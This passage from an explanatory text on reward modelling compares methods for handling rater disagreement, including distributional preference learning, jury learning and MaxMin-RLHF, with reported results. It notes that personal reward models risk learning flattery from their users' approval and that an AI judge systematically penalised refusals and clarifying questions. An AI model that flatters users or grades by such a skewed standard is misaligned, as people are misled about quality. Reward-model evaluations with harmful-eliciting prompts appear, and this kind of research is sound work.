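The paragraph gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 58% of raters would prefer it to two sentences, when only 40% do. Many people would consider the paragraph a fair compromise, but the developer never chose this rule, and it has the known weakness that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer a page to a paragraph, the two-sentence reply would win. Paid raters who don't know how others vote have little reason to try this, but a panel or user group that cares about the outcome might.

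### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues respond by having the reward model output a range of scores for each response, a method they call distributional preference learning. In one version, the model outputs an average μ and a spread s, and the probability that raters prefer A to B is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal curve. In another version, the model spreads probability over a fixed set of possible scores. The spread represents differences in how people or criteria would score the response, so it doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulates.

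They tested this on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, where raters had chosen the more helpful response in one part of the dataset and the less harmful one in the other. Training on both parts together without recording which question each rater had answered creates hidden context. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores the responses themselves explained. For the version with an average and a spread, it was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the mixture. The lower figure showed that the method had detected the missing context.

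They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

| Reward model and training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
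| Fixed set of scores, mixed, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, mixed, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging a response by the low end of its range (the 1st percentile) penalizes answers that do well on one criterion and terribly on the other. Compared with the ordinary mixed model, this roughly halved the rate but lowered accuracy by two points. However, these results come from a reward model choosing between ready-made answers, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on the new scores. The harmlessness model's 3.7% also suggests the simpler precaution of recording which question each rater answered and combining the two scores openly.

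This kind of caution would wrongly reject the response in the Pell Grant example. Its average is 1.2 and its spread is 4.4, so a normal curve puts the 1st percentile at about −9, although no student actually loses more than 1 point. A response that greatly helps a few people can have the same spread as one that greatly harms a few, so judging by the low end rejects both.

#### Can a reward model recognize a divided item?

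Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could be used to identify unseen comparisons that had strongly divided the raters of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In the table, "detection" is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one, so random guessing would give 0.50. For models that give each response a single score, they treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as the sign of division.

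| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Single score, every vote | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Average and spread, trained as Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Average and spread, trained as Zhang and colleagues proposed | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
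| Predicted share of each grade from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Models with single scores did no better than guessing, even when trained on every vote. Training on every vote did make the models less confident, but this included pairs where raters agreed. On those pairs in MultiPref, the average predicted probability for the favored response fell from 79% to 67%.

The new version of the spread model also learns from ties and from how strongly raters prefer a response. It counts a difference of less than 0.5 points as a tie, up to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. It is then trained to match the predicted shares of these verdicts to the actual votes. The earlier version doesn't use ties or strength, which may explain its poor accuracy.

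A detection score of 0.65 is useful but modest. Raters were strongly divided on perhaps 55 to 75 of the 500 comparisons in each test set, so the scores have a margin of error of roughly 0.08. A developer could use such a model to choose which comparisons should get more votes, but shouldn't use it to replace those votes.

Zhang and colleagues also used the grade-predicting model to find the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test in which an AI judge scores responses to real users' requests. In 21 of the top 50 prompts they read, some models had complied and others had refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. In 8, the request was unclear. Models asked the user for clarification six times in those cases, and the judge preferred the other response five times. An AI judge can therefore penalize a developer for following a deliberate policy on a question that divides people.

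### Separate models for groups and persons

Hidden context is no longer hidden if the reward model receives the rater's identity as an input. *Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) does this by predicting how each rater would label an item. The developer chooses the make-up of a jury, and the system draws simulated jurors to match and combines their predicted labels.

Suppose the system predicts that 70% of religious raters and 30% of others would find a joke about religion offensive. A jury of twelve with two religious members would produce about 4.4 objections on average, and one with eight would produce 6.8, enough to change a typical verdict. The approach doesn't settle who should sit on the jury, but it records that choice, whereas the makeup of a majority vote depends on who happened to be recruited. The simulated jurors' votes are only predictions, made without consulting the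 people they represent. When a rater has judged few items, the prediction will rely on what similar people said.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) sorts preferences into groups, fits a reward model for each, and trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. Suppose 60% of people value a short reply at 1 and a long one at 0, the other 40% do the opposite, and everyone values a medium reply at 0.55. The short reply has the highest average, 0.60, but the second group values it at 0, so the max-min rule picks the medium reply, which both groups value at 0.55.

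This protects a minority that would otherwise lose every time, but it also protects groups that don't deserve it. If 3% of raters click at random or share a false belief, and the method identifies them as a group, the model will be trained to satisfy them. Comparing groups is also harder than the example suggests. The Bradley-Terry formula gives large score gaps to a group whose members vote alike and small ones to a group with mixed votes, regardless of how much either group stands to gain or lose. Before the developer can identify the worst-off group, it has to put the groups' scores on a common scale, which can't be derived from the votes.

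Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work of this kind, including MaxMin-RLHF, simulated disagreement by inventing both the features people disagreed about and how often they disagreed. Good results in simulation may not carry over to real raters, who are often inconsistent and belong to overlapping groups.

Another approach trains a language model for each community and weights the models' outputs by each community's share of the population, for example the shares of Democrats and Republicans. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this relies on a strong, hard-to-test assumption that each model represents its community well. It instead uses data on how people answered each question.

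#### Measured effects of who rates

Ali and colleagues also trained models on ratings from one group at a time, using the same number of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. The difference between keeping every grade and taking a majority vote was more than twice as large (0.084), so in this experiment the handling of disagreement affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did.

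The groups of raters differed only moderately. The paper reports that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, but this figure compares odds, so if half of the women called a response toxic, about 45% of the men would. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity.

The results for emotional awareness are harder to interpret. Conservative and Black participants were more likely than liberal and White participants to rate a response as emotionally aware, yet an AI judge scored the models trained on their ratings nearly 5 points lower out of 100. This may be because the judge's standard is closer to that of the liberal and White participants. Two experts checked the judge on 50 responses, with 85% agreement, but this check can't show whether Black or conservative users would find the models less emotionally aware.

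#### Models of one person

Personal reward models need many judgments from each person. To have an 80% chance of detecting that someone prefers shorter replies 60% of the time, a developer needs about 195 judgments from that person in which the replies differ only in length. With fewer, the model may fit chance variation rather than the person's preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues add that a developer should confirm that people have stable preferences before personalizing a model. A model trained on one person's ratings will find some pattern even if the scores are random. For a preference as simple as response length, asking the user takes less work and is more accurate than inferring it from past votes.

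### One standard or several

Training toward one standard makes a model more predictable. Two people who ask the same question about a drug interaction get the same advice, and an outsider can read the standard, test the model against it and object to either. Nobody can inspect thousands of personal reward models, and a harmful one may go unnoticed because it affects so few people.

The objection to a single standard is that it still reflects particular people's views. When a developer fits one score to mixed votes, the standard is an unplanned Borda count over whichever raters the vendor recruited, and outsiders can't inspect it. The need for auditing is therefore a good reason to use a written standard with adjudicated cases, but a weak reason to pool votes and call the result general human preference.

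Training toward several standards preserves real differences between raters, as with the carpet replies, but it also preserves whatever else is in the votes, including errors. A rater who believes a false claim about vaccines differs from other raters as consistently as one who likes long replies. The bias toward flattery seen in Chatbot Arena's votes is a particular risk for personal models, because they learn from the approval of the person who will use them.

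Ali and colleagues argue that developers don't have to choose between safety and inclusion, since the models trained on all the ratings also became the least toxic. Including more views happened to reduce toxicity on their prompts, but developers would have to choose if a sizeable group of raters approved of something dangerous.

Each position is strongest on different questions, and a single response can raise several of them. A developer can use the roles Coyne distinguishes to decide question by question.

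| What raters are there to do | Suitable signal | When to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the designers' standard | An adjudicated label, or a majority vote where nobody has adjudicated | The designers disagree among themselves, so the standard needs work first |
| Supply facts | Votes weighted by reliability on items with verified answers | Raters share a misconception, so a specialist has to check the answer |
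| Report what a community thinks | The share of votes, with groups weighted to match the population | Each item has only two or three votes, so the developer should pool similar items |
| Decide on the public's behalf | Whatever rule the panel and developer agreed on beforehand | The same minority loses every time |

Coyne regards majority rule as the usual starting point for a panel with authority. Part of its appeal is that people who lose on one issue can expect to win on others. That reasoning fails for a group that always loses, so extra weight or a max-min rule is best justified in that case. A jury of simulated members fits the third row better than the last, because predicting people's votes may be a fair way to estimate their opinions but doesn't give them a say.

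For the carpet question, a specialist would first confirm that neither reply's advice would damage the carpet, and no number of votes should override that finding. The disagreement over length can then remain unresolved, with a medium-length reply as the default and a longer one for users who ask.

A developer can switch methods later only if it has kept the individual votes. The public releases of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally contained only combined labels. Zhang and colleagues could study the disagreements because the datasets' creators still had the individual votes and agreed to release them.
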